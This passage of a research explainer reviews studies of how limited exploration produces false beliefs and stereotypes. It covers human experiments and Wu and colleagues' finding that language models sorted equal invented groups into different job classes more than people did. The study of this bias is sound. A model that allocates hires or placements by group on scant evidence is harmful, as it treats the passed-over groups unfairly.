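Bai, Fiske and Griffiths tested the idea on 2,404 people in two online experiments. Participants visited the fictional Toma City, home to four groups called the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In each of 40 rounds, they chose one person to help them with a small business, and earned a point, worth one cent, if that person helped. In the main version, members of every group helped nine times in ten. At the end, participants estimated how many times out of 100 each group would help.

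Experiment 1 also had a control condition in which the program chose whom participants met and gave them exactly ten meetings with each group. The main comparison is between the 45 people in that condition and 55 who chose for themselves. Experiment 2 repeated both conditions and added two more, with about 500 people in each of the four. In one of the new conditions, each participant watched an earlier participant's sequence of choices and outcomes. In the other, participants saw the earlier choices in the same order, but the researchers shuffled the outcomes.

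| Experiment | Condition | Average meetings with each group | Estimated help out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chose for themselves | 22, 10, 7, 5 | 86, 67, 57, 42 |
| 1 | Met people at random | 10 each | 93, 88, 83, 76 |
| 2 | Chose for themselves | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 84, 72, 62, 52 |
| 2 | Watched another person's choices and outcomes | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 89, 75, 65, 54 |
| 2 | Watched another person's choices, outcomes shuffled | 20, 10, 8, 6 | 91, 79, 70, 59 |
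| 2 | Met people at random | 10 each | 90, 84, 77, 68 |

The meetings in the uneven conditions add up to 44 rather than 40, perhaps because the averages leave out groups that a participant never met.

The researchers ranked each person's groups before averaging, which creates some spread by itself, because even random errors produce a highest and a lowest estimate. The random condition therefore serves as the baseline. In experiment 1, the gap between the top and bottom estimates was 44 points for people who chose for themselves and 17 for people who met the groups at random. In experiment 2, the gaps were 32 and 22. Choices were almost as lopsided in experiment 2, but they affected beliefs much less. Experiment 2 had about ten times as many people in these two conditions, so its result deserves more weight.

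The researchers used the watching conditions to test whether the bias comes from the evidence or from being in control. Participants who watched someone else's game formed beliefs at least as uneven as those of participants who made their own choices, so an uneven sample is enough to produce the bias without a sense of control. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes, estimates were slightly less spread out than when participants watched the original sequence, which suggests that the order of rewards also has a small effect.

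People's inferences may have added to the problem. After shuffling, the outcomes were unrelated to how often the earlier player had chosen each group, so the least-met group should have helped about nine times in ten. A Bayesian learner who began with no view and met that group six times at that rate would estimate 80, but participants estimated 59. Ranking explains part of the difference, since the lowest estimate was 68 even among people who had met every group ten times. But people may also give lower estimates for groups they hardly know.

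The false beliefs extended beyond the rewards, as people who chose for themselves in experiment 1 also rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence. In a separate condition, participants were told beforehand that one group was wealthy and generous, and their estimates varied even more. Without such a hint, the favourite depended on early luck, so one participant might prefer the Tufas and another the Wekis. The experiments therefore explain how an individual could form a stereotype from early luck, but not why a whole society would share it. Wu and colleagues later turned the game into the hiring task they gave to language models.

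### Learning traps without bad luck

Chance plays a part in all these cases, because the same group sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But in *The limits of learning* (2018), Rich and Gureckis showed that people can form lasting false beliefs even when outcomes are perfectly predictable. They call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a learning trap. The hot stove effect and paying attention to too few features can each create one.

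In their task, cartoon bees differ in four features: legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Two of these features determine what a bee does. For instance, bees with both spots and antennae might sting, while all the others give honey. The player decides whether to approach each bee and learns what it does only by approaching.

The trap begins when a player is stung by a spotted bee with antennae and guesses that the spots are the warning sign. The player then pays less attention to antennae and avoids every spotted bee. The stings stop, so the rule appears to work perfectly. This belief about a whole category is partly right, since all the dangerous bees have spots. But half the spotted bees are harmless, and by avoiding them the player gives up a third of the available honey.

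Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) report in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* that only about 20 per cent of participants in the 2018 experiments learned the full rule, and about 45 per cent settled on a single feature.

In 2015, Rich and Gureckis compared two kinds of feedback with 101 people. Some learned only about the bees they approached, while others also learned what the avoided bees would have done. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time and the second 81.5 per cent. In simulations from the same study, a learner fell into the trap only if it narrowed its attention and its feedback depended on its choices. With the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees, it learned the correct rule. The random condition in Toma City also corrected beliefs by changing which cases people saw, without showing them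 more cases.

Early experience affects how many people fall into the learning trap. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) arranged the first 24 trials so that one feature seemed to predict every sting. Among people who learned only from the bees they approached, 43 per cent ended up using a one-feature rule, compared with 21 per cent when the bees came in random order. When people got feedback on every bee, the figure was below 10 per cent whatever the order. The researchers also tried to prevent the trap by showing every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one, but 29 per cent still fell into it, which was no better than with a random order.

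Frequent disappointment can help, as it did with the two equal options in the experiments by Harris and colleagues. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) reversed the payoffs so that most bees lost participants a point and a few gained them three. The odds of using the full rule rather than a one-feature rule in the final test were about eight times higher than with the usual payoffs. The researchers suggest that losses draw attention and lead people to explore more combinations. Age may also matter. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) found that children explored and learned more than adults in another approach-or-avoid task.

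People rarely escape a learning trap by themselves. In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, none of the 19 trapped participants who just kept playing for another 64 trials found the full rule. About a third of the 25 who could also see the choices of a partner using the full rule found it. Seeing the choices of a partner trapped by the other feature helped very few, even though this partner regularly approached bees the participant was wrongly avoiding. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), a later series of five experiments by Budiono and colleagues, again found that most people stayed trapped after watching someone use the best rule. The main obstacle seemed to be working out the partner's rule from the choices alone.

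Even deliberate checking can fail to correct the false belief. A player who suspects that some spotted bees are safe and approaches one at random has an even chance of being stung, and a sting would seem to confirm that spotted bees are dangerous. To learn from the test, the player would have to notice the antennae, which they have stopped looking at.

### Whether to call it an error

Bai, Fiske and Griffiths describe the exploration in Toma City as "locally adaptive" because it serves the players' aim of earning rewards. Regret is zero whenever the groups are equal, so the players make no mistakes by that measure. The researchers also computed the best possible policy for 40 rounds, and it too led to uneven choices and beliefs. Uneven choices among equal groups therefore don't, on their own, show that a person or a language model explores badly.

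This justifies the choices better than the beliefs. After 40 rounds with other groups, a Thompson sampler that has never tried the Wekis estimates their success rate at 0.5, but its curve for them is still flat, so a rate of 0.9 is as plausible as 0.1. A person with the same evidence ought to say "I don't know". Someone who concludes that Wekis are less helpful than Tufas has made a mistake that the algorithm does not make. The experiments can't show how many people made this mistake, because participants gave a single number for each group and didn't say how sure they were. An answer of 50 could mean ignorance or a firm belief that Wekis help half the time.

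The bee trap is harder to justify because it costs the players themselves money. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who learned only from bees they approached averaged about 98 points if they mostly used a one-feature rule and 123 if they mostly used the full rule. Exploring would have been worth the risk. In the version Budiono and colleagues used, a sting loses the player 5 points and a harmless bee earns 1. With 64 trials left, a player who discovers the second feature gains 16 points, enough to offset three stings.

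A choice can also be sensible for the person who makes it and still harm others. Regret measures only the chooser's losses, so it leaves out the jobs that people in B lose if the manager stops hiring from that group. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths call such effects collateral damage, and state that their account does not justify stereotypes.

*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) shows how the damage can spread through a whole labour market. In its model, many firms hire one worker each, one after another, and can see how all earlier hires turned out. The firms have no prejudice and the groups are equally skilled, but the firms must learn from past hires how to interpret each group's qualifications. Since each firm hires only once, it gains nothing from experiments that would help later firms.

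If the groups are the same size, differences between candidates eventually correct early mistakes, and total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms. If one group is a minority, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of firms. An unlucky early record makes the minority's best candidates look ordinary, and there are so many majority candidates that one of them nearly always looks better. Each firm picks the candidate who seems best on the evidence, so firms keep passing over better minority workers, and with few of them hired, the record has little chance to improve. All the firms rely on the same record, so they share the same false belief, which the separate players in Toma City could not do.

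Exploring more also has a downside. Denrell and March point out that people who learn more slowly or less precisely are less likely to reject a good option after a bad start, but more likely to persist with a poor one. A player in Toma City would have lost nothing, on average, by giving the Wekis another ten rounds, but couldn't have known that without trying them. In a city where Wekis helped only one time in ten, the player would have lost eight points over those rounds.

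## The hiring game: language models sort equal groups into different jobs

In the Toma City experiments that Bai, Fiske and Griffiths ran in 2022, the main difference a player could find between two groups was that one seemed more helpful. Real stereotypes are more detailed. For example, people may think of one nationality as capable but untrustworthy and another as friendly but incompetent. To see whether ordinary choices could produce such beliefs, the three psychologists added jobs to the game. Wu and colleagues then gave the new version to language models.

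### How people play it

In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (2025), Bai, Griffiths and Fiske told participants that the mayor of Toma City had hired them to fill 40 vacancies, one at a time. Each vacancy had four applicants, one each from the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki groups. The participant chose one, learned whether that person was a good fit, and earned a cent if so. Participants did not know that, for every job, nine in ten people from each group were a good fit.

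The game has 20 real jobs, grouped into four classes by how warm and competent Americans consider the people who do them. According to the supplement to *Costly Exploration*, 100 people rated 24 occupations, and the researchers dropped four, including truck driver, that did not fall clearly into one class. Raters saw doctors and teachers as warm and competent, lawyers and bankers as competent but cold, childcare aides and waiters as warm but less competent, and janitors and cashiers as neither warm nor competent.

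Players can use the classes to generalise. Someone who has seen a Reku succeed as a custodian may then choose Rekus as dishwashers and cashiers without having seen a Reku do either job. One participant gave Aimas most of the jobs like doctor, Tufas the jobs like lawyer, Wekis the jobs like childcare aide and Rekus the jobs like janitor. This participant later rated Aimas as warm and competent and Rekus as neither. Few people sorted the groups this neatly, and Bai and colleagues stress how much individuals varied.

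The main experiment had 403 participants. About half chose for themselves, and the others watched the mayor choose at random. The researchers measured how evenly the hires fell across the 16 combinations of group and job class using entropy, which is highest, at 2.77, when every combination is equally common. Entropy averaged 2.17 for people who chose and 2.65 for people who watched. The researchers then asked participants to make recommendations from among 100 new applicants per group. Recommendations by those who had chosen were just as uneven as their earlier hires, at 2.17, compared with 2.61 for those who had watched.

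Choosing had a weaker effect on beliefs. Participants rated each group's warmth and competence from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated how far apart the four groups' ratings were. The average spread was 1.86 for people who chose and 1.53 for people who watched random hiring. Most of the spread therefore appeared even without sorting, perhaps because people saw patterns in noise or gave ratings somewhat at random. The watchers also saw more even evidence and had no control over it, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. The 2022 experiments had separated them and found that uneven evidence was enough to distort beliefs.

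### Giving the game to language models

Wu and colleagues turned the game into a conversation. In the opening message, they describe Toma City, list the 20 jobs in four unlabelled classes, and ask the model to make as many good hires as possible. Each later message announces a vacancy and the four applicants, and the model replies with the name of a group. The next message reports whether the hire earned one point or none. Earlier rounds stay in the conversation, so the model has the full record for each choice.

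Each model played 30 games with chain-of-thought prompting and 30 with direct prompting, which asks for the answer alone. The jobs were in a new order each time. The leading models in the January 2026 version of the paper were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 72B, along with OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which use extended reasoning. The researchers also tested older and smaller models from the same families.

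The instructions encourage a search for differences. They include the line "jobs may require different kinds of skills", and the model gets no information about a candidate except their group. It could reasonably treat the group as relevant. But the researchers took the prompts from the human studies, so this can't easily explain why models would sort the groups more than people do.

### How the researchers measure sorting

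The main measure is the stratification index. For each group, it takes the share of that group's hires in each of the four job classes and calculates the entropy of those shares, this time in bits:

$$H(p_g) = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{g,j}\,\log_2 p_{g,j}$$

A group spread evenly over the four classes has an entropy of 2, and a group with all its jobs in one class has an entropy of 0. The index is the average shortfall from 2, taken over groups and then over games:

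$$\mathrm{SI} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{games}}\Big[\,2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{groups}}\big[H(p_g)\big]\Big]$$

Suppose Tufas get eight jobs like doctor, one like lawyer, one like childcare aide and none like janitor in one game. Their shares are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits, so the Tufas' contribution to the average is 2 − 0.92 = 1.08. If every group worked in only one class of job, the index would be 2.

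Random hiring still produces a shortfall, because ten hires seldom fall evenly into four classes. A split of 5, 2, 2 and 1, for example, is quite ordinary and has a shortfall of 0.24. If each of a group's ten jobs is equally likely to come from any class, the expected shortfall is about 0.25, which is also the score Wu and colleagues report for random assignment.

The shortfall grows quickly with fewer hires. A group hired only once has all its jobs in one class, so its shortfall is the maximum of 2, whatever the model's reason for that hire. How much this matters depends on how the groups are averaged, which the paper leaves ambiguous. Its definition reads like a plain average over the four groups, but its proof that the index equals mutual information (a standard measure of how much a person's group reveals about the job) weights each group by its share of the hires.

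The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives Tufas 37 of the 40 jobs, spread almost evenly over the classes, and hires one person from each of the other groups. The index is 0.15 when weighted by hires and 1.50 with equal weights. The higher value would look like severe sorting by job, although the real problem is that the model hardly hires anyone but Tufas. A model that hired only Tufas would score 0 when weighted by hires. The index therefore measures which jobs groups get, and it may not show when a group gets almost no jobs.

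A second measure, between-group divergence, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the groups with each other. It is 0 when two groups have the same mix of jobs and 1 when their jobs don't overlap. If Tufas have 8, 1, 1 and 0 jobs in the four classes and Wekis have 0, 1, 1 and 8, the divergence is 0.80. If both have 8, 1, 1 and 0, the divergence is 0, even though each group still has a shortfall of 1.08.

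Wu and colleagues apply the same calculation to one group in two different games to see whether each group ends up in the same jobs each time. They call the average the group assignment stochasticity index. A low value means that a model keeps giving a group such as the Tufas the same kinds of work, which would suggest that it associated the group's name with those jobs before the game began.

### How much models sorted the groups

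The leading models sorted the groups considerably more than people did:

| Who made the hires | Stratification index | Between-group divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Leading models, average | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.80 |

Among the models without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting had the highest index, 1.79. Qwen 2.5 72B with chain-of-thought prompting had the lowest, 0.89, and its margin of error (0.72 to 1.05) includes the human score.

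The researchers seem to have given the groups equal weights, judging by o3's scores. If they had weighted by hires, an index of 1.83 would mean that each group had one class almost to itself, and the divergence between groups would be about 0.9 or higher. The published figure of 0.80 fits better with games in which o3 hired one group only a few times, for jobs that mostly went to another group. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from groups that the models seldom hired. Seldom hiring a group is also unequal treatment, but not the kind the index is meant to measure.

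The models also had all the earlier results in the conversation, while people had to remember up to 39 of them. A person who forgets that the last two Reku cashiers did well is more likely to try another group, and will look less biased without exploring more skilfully.

Newer and larger models sorted more than their predecessors in every family the researchers compared. Claude Sonnet 4's index under direct prompting was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model. Haiku must therefore have scored about 0.22 or less, no higher than random assignment. A model can score this low by working through the four names in order and ignoring the results, so a low score doesn't mean that it reasons fairly. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models sort more because they draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. This would also explain why the models that sorted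 most in the game tended to do best on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for familiar stereotypes.

Later models seem to continue the trend. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models tested by then. The article gives no separate scores for these three, but it repeats the finding that newer models sort more. It puts the models' average at 65 per cent above people's, the same gap as in the paper's January version.

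The result does not depend on the story about the mayor or on earning points. In one variation, the models assigned refugees to Canadian cities, and in another they assigned conscripts to military camps. In both, the researchers gave no points and asked only for successful placements. The average index was 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted the groups (1.11 and 1.42) when set up as agents that hire by calling a tool. Changing the temperature or the prompt had limited effects on sorting, while relevant details about the candidates and a bonus for varied hiring reduced it more.

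### Whether models learn the sorting during the game

The jobs each group ended up in mostly varied from game to game, whereas associations from the models' training data should have produced the same sorting each time. The stochasticity index averaged 0.52 for the leading models and 0.47 for people. To see how existing stereotypes score on this measure, Wu and colleagues repeated the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates and jobs that people associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted these candidates heavily, with indices from 1.21 to 1.52, but the stochasticity index fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, so the models were largely repeating stereotypes they already had.

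Two of the models that sorted the invented groups most heavily are partial exceptions, because they apparently repeated some assignments from game to game. If a model confined every group to one class and chose the classes at random in each game, two games would put a given group in the same class one time in four, and the stochasticity index would be 0.75. The index was 0.48 for o3, which came close to complete sorting, and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting, which is as low as one of the results for real ethnic groups.

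The researchers also tested whether the repetition might come from built-in associations. They gave five models single vacancies with no history, 400 for each type of prompt, and calculated one index for each set of 400 hires. The results ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, whereas chance alone would produce an index of only about 0.02 with 400 independent hires. Wu and colleagues instead compare the results with 0.25, the random score for games of 40 hires, and conclude that the models had no built-in associations because every result is lower.

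Several models therefore had slight leanings before seeing any results, although these may have involved particular jobs rather than whole classes. Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompting had the highest score, 0.23, and also repeated its assignments most in the full game. With chain-of-thought prompting, its score was only 0.08, and its assignments in the full game varied much more (a stochasticity index of 0.61). The order of the names may also have had an effect, since the published prompt always lists the Tufas first and the Wekis last. For most models, though, the evidence supports the researchers' view that the sorting developed from what happened in each game.

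### Whether sorting means exploring too little

The groups are equal, as in the 2022 game, so the models could not have made more good hires by treating them alike. The main result is therefore evidence about fairness and about how much early outcomes influence later choices, but it can't show that models fail to get the best from their options.

Nor does a high index necessarily mean that a model tried few groups. Suppose a player picks a group at random for each class of job at the start and never changes it, whatever the results. There are 256 ways to assign four groups to four classes, and they lead to these scores:

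| How the four job classes are divided | Ways out of 256 | Index weighted by hires | Index with equal weights for groups hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups have one each | 24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One group has two, two others have one each | 144 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Two groups have two each | 36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One group has three, another has one | 48 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| One group has all four | 4 | 0 | 0 |
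| Average | | 1.32 | 1.49 |

The leading models' average of 1.39 is roughly what this completely rigid player would score. People scored much lower, at 0.84, so they must have changed their minds more often or chosen less consistently.

The models that sorted most heavily scored higher than the rigid player, which means they usually gave different classes to different groups. To do that, they had to explore by trying several groups early on. They then seem to have treated one or two successes as showing what each group was good at, and seldom tested the group in other work. A player who explored even less and gave the Tufas every job after one early success could score 0.

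A learner may also sort the groups because of an assumption about how abilities are related. Bai and colleagues simulated players who used Thompson sampling in the hiring game. Each simulated player describes a job with two numbers, one for status and one for trust, so that doctor is (1, 1), lawyer (1, −1), childcare aide (−1, 1) and janitor (−1, −1). It estimates a pair of weights $\theta_g$ for each group and predicts success from the job's numbers $x$:

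$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^{\top}\theta_g}}$$

At the start, the weights are centred on zero and every prediction is 0.5. Suppose a Tufa then succeeds as a doctor. With the starting uncertainty the researchers used, the most plausible value for each of the Tufas' weights rises to about 0.34. The predicted chance of success for Tufas becomes 0.66 as doctors, stays at 0.5 as lawyers and falls to 0.34 as janitors. Because doctor and janitor have opposite numbers, a success in one job lowers the predicted chance of success in the other. The player is now more likely to give the next janitor's job to an untried group, although it has no evidence that Tufas make poor janitors.

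Tech Brew describes a language model making the same inference in reverse. After feedback that someone it had hired was not a good doctor, the model avoided hiring that person's group as doctors and hired them as janitors instead. One failure is very weak evidence about how the group would do as doctors, and no evidence that they would make good janitors. The idea that people unsuited to one kind of work suit the other must have come from the model.

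With this assumption, the simulated players sorted more than people did. Their entropy was 0.65 below that of random choosers, compared with 0.48 for people. This entropy covers the whole table of groups and jobs, so it also falls when a player favours one group overall, and it can't be compared directly with the language models' scores. Still, the result shows that a standard algorithm for balancing exploration and exploitation can make more lopsided choices than people do in this game.

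### When most hires fail

The high success rate makes it easy to settle on one group for each class of job. With 90 per cent success and about ten vacancies in each class, a player who keeps the same group after a success and switches after a failure has a 39 per cent chance of filling every vacancy in a class from one group. At 10 per cent success, the same player would switch after nine hires in ten and would hardly sort the groups at all.

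People behave much as this suggests. Bai and colleagues cut the success rate to 10 per cent for 199 participants without telling them. The entropy of their hires was 2.55, compared with 2.13 for a new set of participants with a 90 per cent success rate. The 10 per cent group also rated the groups closer together on warmth and competence, with a spread of 1.26 rather than 1.89.

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on their leading models, leaving out o3 and DeepSeek-R1 because of the cost. Sorting fell, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, but only GPT-4o with direct prompting and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain-of-thought scored below random assignment. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 when it wrote out its reasoning and 1.23 when it did not. Early success does not easily explain the second figure, because nine hires in ten were failing. Unless the score comes from groups it rarely hired,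 the model must have kept giving the same groups the same jobs despite repeated failures.

Giving every job the same success rate, whether 10 or 90 per cent, is artificial, so the researchers also tried a more realistic mixture. They asked GPT-4o what percentage of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, from 6 to 87 per cent, as the success rates for all four groups. Doctors and similar jobs had the lowest rates, and janitors and cashiers the highest. GPT-4o, which had sorted least at 10 per cent, now had an index of 0.82 with direct prompting, about the same as people's score at 90 per cent, and 0.60 with chain-of-thought.

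Lower success rates make models sort less, but we can't infer from this whether they explore well, because the groups were equal in all these games and no pattern of hiring was better than any other. A model that simply switched groups after every failure would look fair when most hires fail and biased when most succeed, even though it followed the same rule in both cases.

### What models say about the groups

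Wu and colleagues describe the sorting as bias, but in the main game they recorded only whom the models hired, whereas human participants also rated the groups' warmth and competence afterwards. As in the experiment with two animal communities, choices alone can't show whether a belief is weak or firm.

A model with a slight preference for Tufas as doctors might make exactly the same hires as one convinced that Wekis could never practise medicine, but the first model would be much easier to correct. It would also be less likely to pass on a stereotype if asked to describe the groups.

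The researchers came closest to measuring the models' beliefs in a version where the groups really did differ. Each group had a 90 per cent success rate in one class of job and rates of 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the other three. After the last hire, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed at a job from each class.

After 40 vacancies, the models named the best group 26.3 per cent of the time and the worst 23.3 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent for each. They did no better when given 80 vacancies and told so in advance, naming the best group 26.2 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that early feedback influenced the models so strongly that they could not adapt their exploration to do better in the long run.

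Part of the difficulty is the task itself, because 40 vacancies allow only two or three trials of each group in each class, far too few to distinguish 90 per cent from 85. A player who tried every group equally often and then named the one with the best record would be right only about a third of the time with 40 vacancies and 39 per cent of the time with 80. The models did worse than this player in both cases, and the gap was larger with 80 vacancies.

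This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they were asked to make good hires, and doing that well does not mean continuing to try every group equally. The question also required them to name one group, so they could not answer that there was no clear difference.

In this version, sorting can at least reduce the number of good hires. Always matching the best group to each class would give an expected 36 good hires in 40, while matching them at random would give 33. That difference is only three hires, so settling on the wrong group does little harm. A much larger difference between the options would better test whether models explore enough.

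## When one option really is better: models that settle too early

In the hiring game, a model that settled on the wrong groups lost only a few good hires. Settling early does more harm when one option is clearly better and many choices remain.

Suppose one option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and a greedy chooser tries each once. The chance that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. The chooser then never returns to the better option, like the manager who never hired from B again. Both options fail in another 20 per cent of cases. If the chooser then breaks ties at random, it stays with the first option to succeed, and 45 per cent of the time that is the worse one. The chance that a greedy chooser gets stuck with the worse option for good is therefore at least 29 per cent.

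A mistake like this is hard to detect from the rewards. Over the 48 rounds left in a 50-round game, it reduces the player's successes by 4.8 on average, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 3.5. Even trying each option 25 times does not always prevent the mistake, because the better option would be ahead only about 76 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Researchers therefore study the pattern of choices as well as the reward.

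### GPT-4 in 2024

Much of the research on exploration in language models starts from the 2024 study by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, although its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) are long out of date. The models chose among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other four 40 per cent. The basic prompt listed the past rounds and asked the model to choose a button without writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds with this prompt. In more than 60 per cent of those games, it chose the best button only a few times and then never again.

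The researchers call this a suffix failure, and playing for longer can't fix it. They also found an opposite problem, a "uniform-like failure", in which the model kept pressing all five buttons about equally often and so never used what it had learned.

In the main tests, which lasted 100 rounds, the researchers varied the prompt. They could add a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, replace the list of rounds with each button's average and number of presses, ask for chain-of-thought, or have the model give a probability for each button and let a program pick one using those probabilities. The evenness score below is five times the share of rounds that went to the least-pressed button, so a score of 1 means that all the buttons were pressed equally often.

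| Chooser | Games without the best button in the last 50 rounds | Evenness | Greedy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| GPT-4, summary only | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought only | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4, probabilities only | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
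| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain-of-thought | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

GPT-4 played only ten games with each prompt, so the differences between 50, 60 and 70 per cent mean little. The last column is more informative. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best button about as often as the greedy rule did, yet only half its choices were greedy. When the prompt included a summary of the averages, GPT-4 chose the button with the highest average so far almost every time, and still explored too little.

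Only the prompt that combined the hint, the summary and chain-of-thought avoided both kinds of failure. In a longer test of 40 games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 with this prompt never pressed the best button in the second half in 3 per cent of games, compared with 2 per cent for UCB. With the raw list instead of the summary, the figure was 12 per cent. GPT-4 often ignored the instruction to write out its working unless the prompt repeated it at the end, and without that reminder it abandoned the best button in three games out of ten.

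Rewards alone would have been misleading. The median total reward over 100 rounds was higher with the basic prompt than with UCB, because when GPT-4 happened to settle on the best button, it wasted no rounds on the others. The problem was much smaller in an easier game with four buttons and a gap of 0.5, where GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most of the prompts.

### Reading the record and suggesting what to try

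GPT-4 might have failed because it explored too little or because it misread the list of results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* In their simplest test, the model saw a list of past results for all five buttons and had to pick the button with the highest average, which required no exploration. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the list was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes. Part of GPT-4's trouble in 2024 was therefore misreading the results, a problem newer models have overcome for lists of this kind.

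They still have trouble with more complicated records. In another test, the payoff from each button depended on numbers shown on a screen. The GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none did as well as linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to the data. In a version with objects and animals instead of numbers, the payoffs did not follow a straight line. Regression picked the right action only 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did worse. These models had no tools. On the numerical test, GPT-4 with Python did better than GPT-5.2 without it, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that can calculate with software.

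Models helped more when they suggested which options to try. Harris and Slivkins used 1,682 films and the ratings of 943 people. For each person, a model suggested ten films, and UCB then chose among those ten for 1,000 rounds, earning up to one point a round. Films suggested by Mistral-7B earned an average of 735 points and those suggested by Qwen-2.5 earned 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. When the models suggested 19 films, both models' suggestions earned more than a selection of one film from each genre.

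GPT-4o did well at a similar task, proposing titles for scientific papers after reading their abstracts. The score measured how close each title was in meaning to the real one. In experimental particle physics, five suggestions from the model scored 0.83, compared with 0.52 for five existing titles that a search program picked for relevance and variety.

In these tests, the model used its general knowledge to narrow a huge number of options to a few good ones, and a standard algorithm decided how often to try each. This is useful when there are too many options to test, but it doesn't show that the model would divide the trials sensibly on its own. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward a model loses by exploring badly from the reward it loses by making poor use of what it finds. It found that models with stronger language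 and reasoning skills tended to explore better.

### Choosing between two peers

Better reading does not guarantee that a model will try both options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two simulated peers. Peer A answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and peer B 50 per cent, as in the opening calculation. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 games.

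For all three models, the games fell into two groups, one in which the model chose peer A almost every time and one in which it almost never did. UCB's games formed a single cluster, in which it mostly chose A but kept trying B. The prompt resembled the one that had worked for GPT-4 in 2024. It included a summary of each peer's record, an instruction to reason carefully and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The earlier success therefore did not carry over to a slightly different task.

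Fifty rounds are too few to identify the better peer reliably, so any chooser would do badly in some games. But the models also split in this way when the two peers were equally good, which suggests they settled on whichever peer did well early. GPT-5's choices were somewhat more spread out than the other models', though still far from UCB's.

Qwen2.5-7B did especially badly. In half its games in a follow-up with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. A model that picked a peer at random and never switched would do no worse. A greedy chooser that tried each peer once would end up with the worse one in at most 38 per cent of games.

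Choi and colleagues also let models consult each other on difficult science questions. GPT-5 could ask Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, and it chose Qwen in 294 of 297 exchanges. Qwen may well have been the best of the three, but GPT-5 had hardly any evidence about the other two. In another test, each of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B held a different passage of text, and only two passages were relevant to a given question. The relevant passages moved from copy to copy, so there was little reason to keep asking the same peer. The copies often did so anyway, and their regret was higher than if they had picked peers at random.

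These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They show that early commitment continued in models after GPT-4, but they are not evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

### Simple bandits with newer models

Some newer models explore a simple bandit well, at least when nothing in the wording misleads them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B on three options that gave 75, 50 and 25 points. They scaled regret so that always choosing the best option would score 0, always choosing the worst would score 1, and choosing at random would score about 0.5.

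When the options had meaningless labels such as "f4tjo5", Gemini and Qwen scored 0.15 or 0.16, about the same as UCB. OLMo scored 0.29 when the prompt described the task as a bandit problem, but 0.47 when it presented the same task as farming or recommending clothes. This test was much easier than the one GPT-4 failed, because the prompt supplied the averages and, in the main version, each option always gave the same reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

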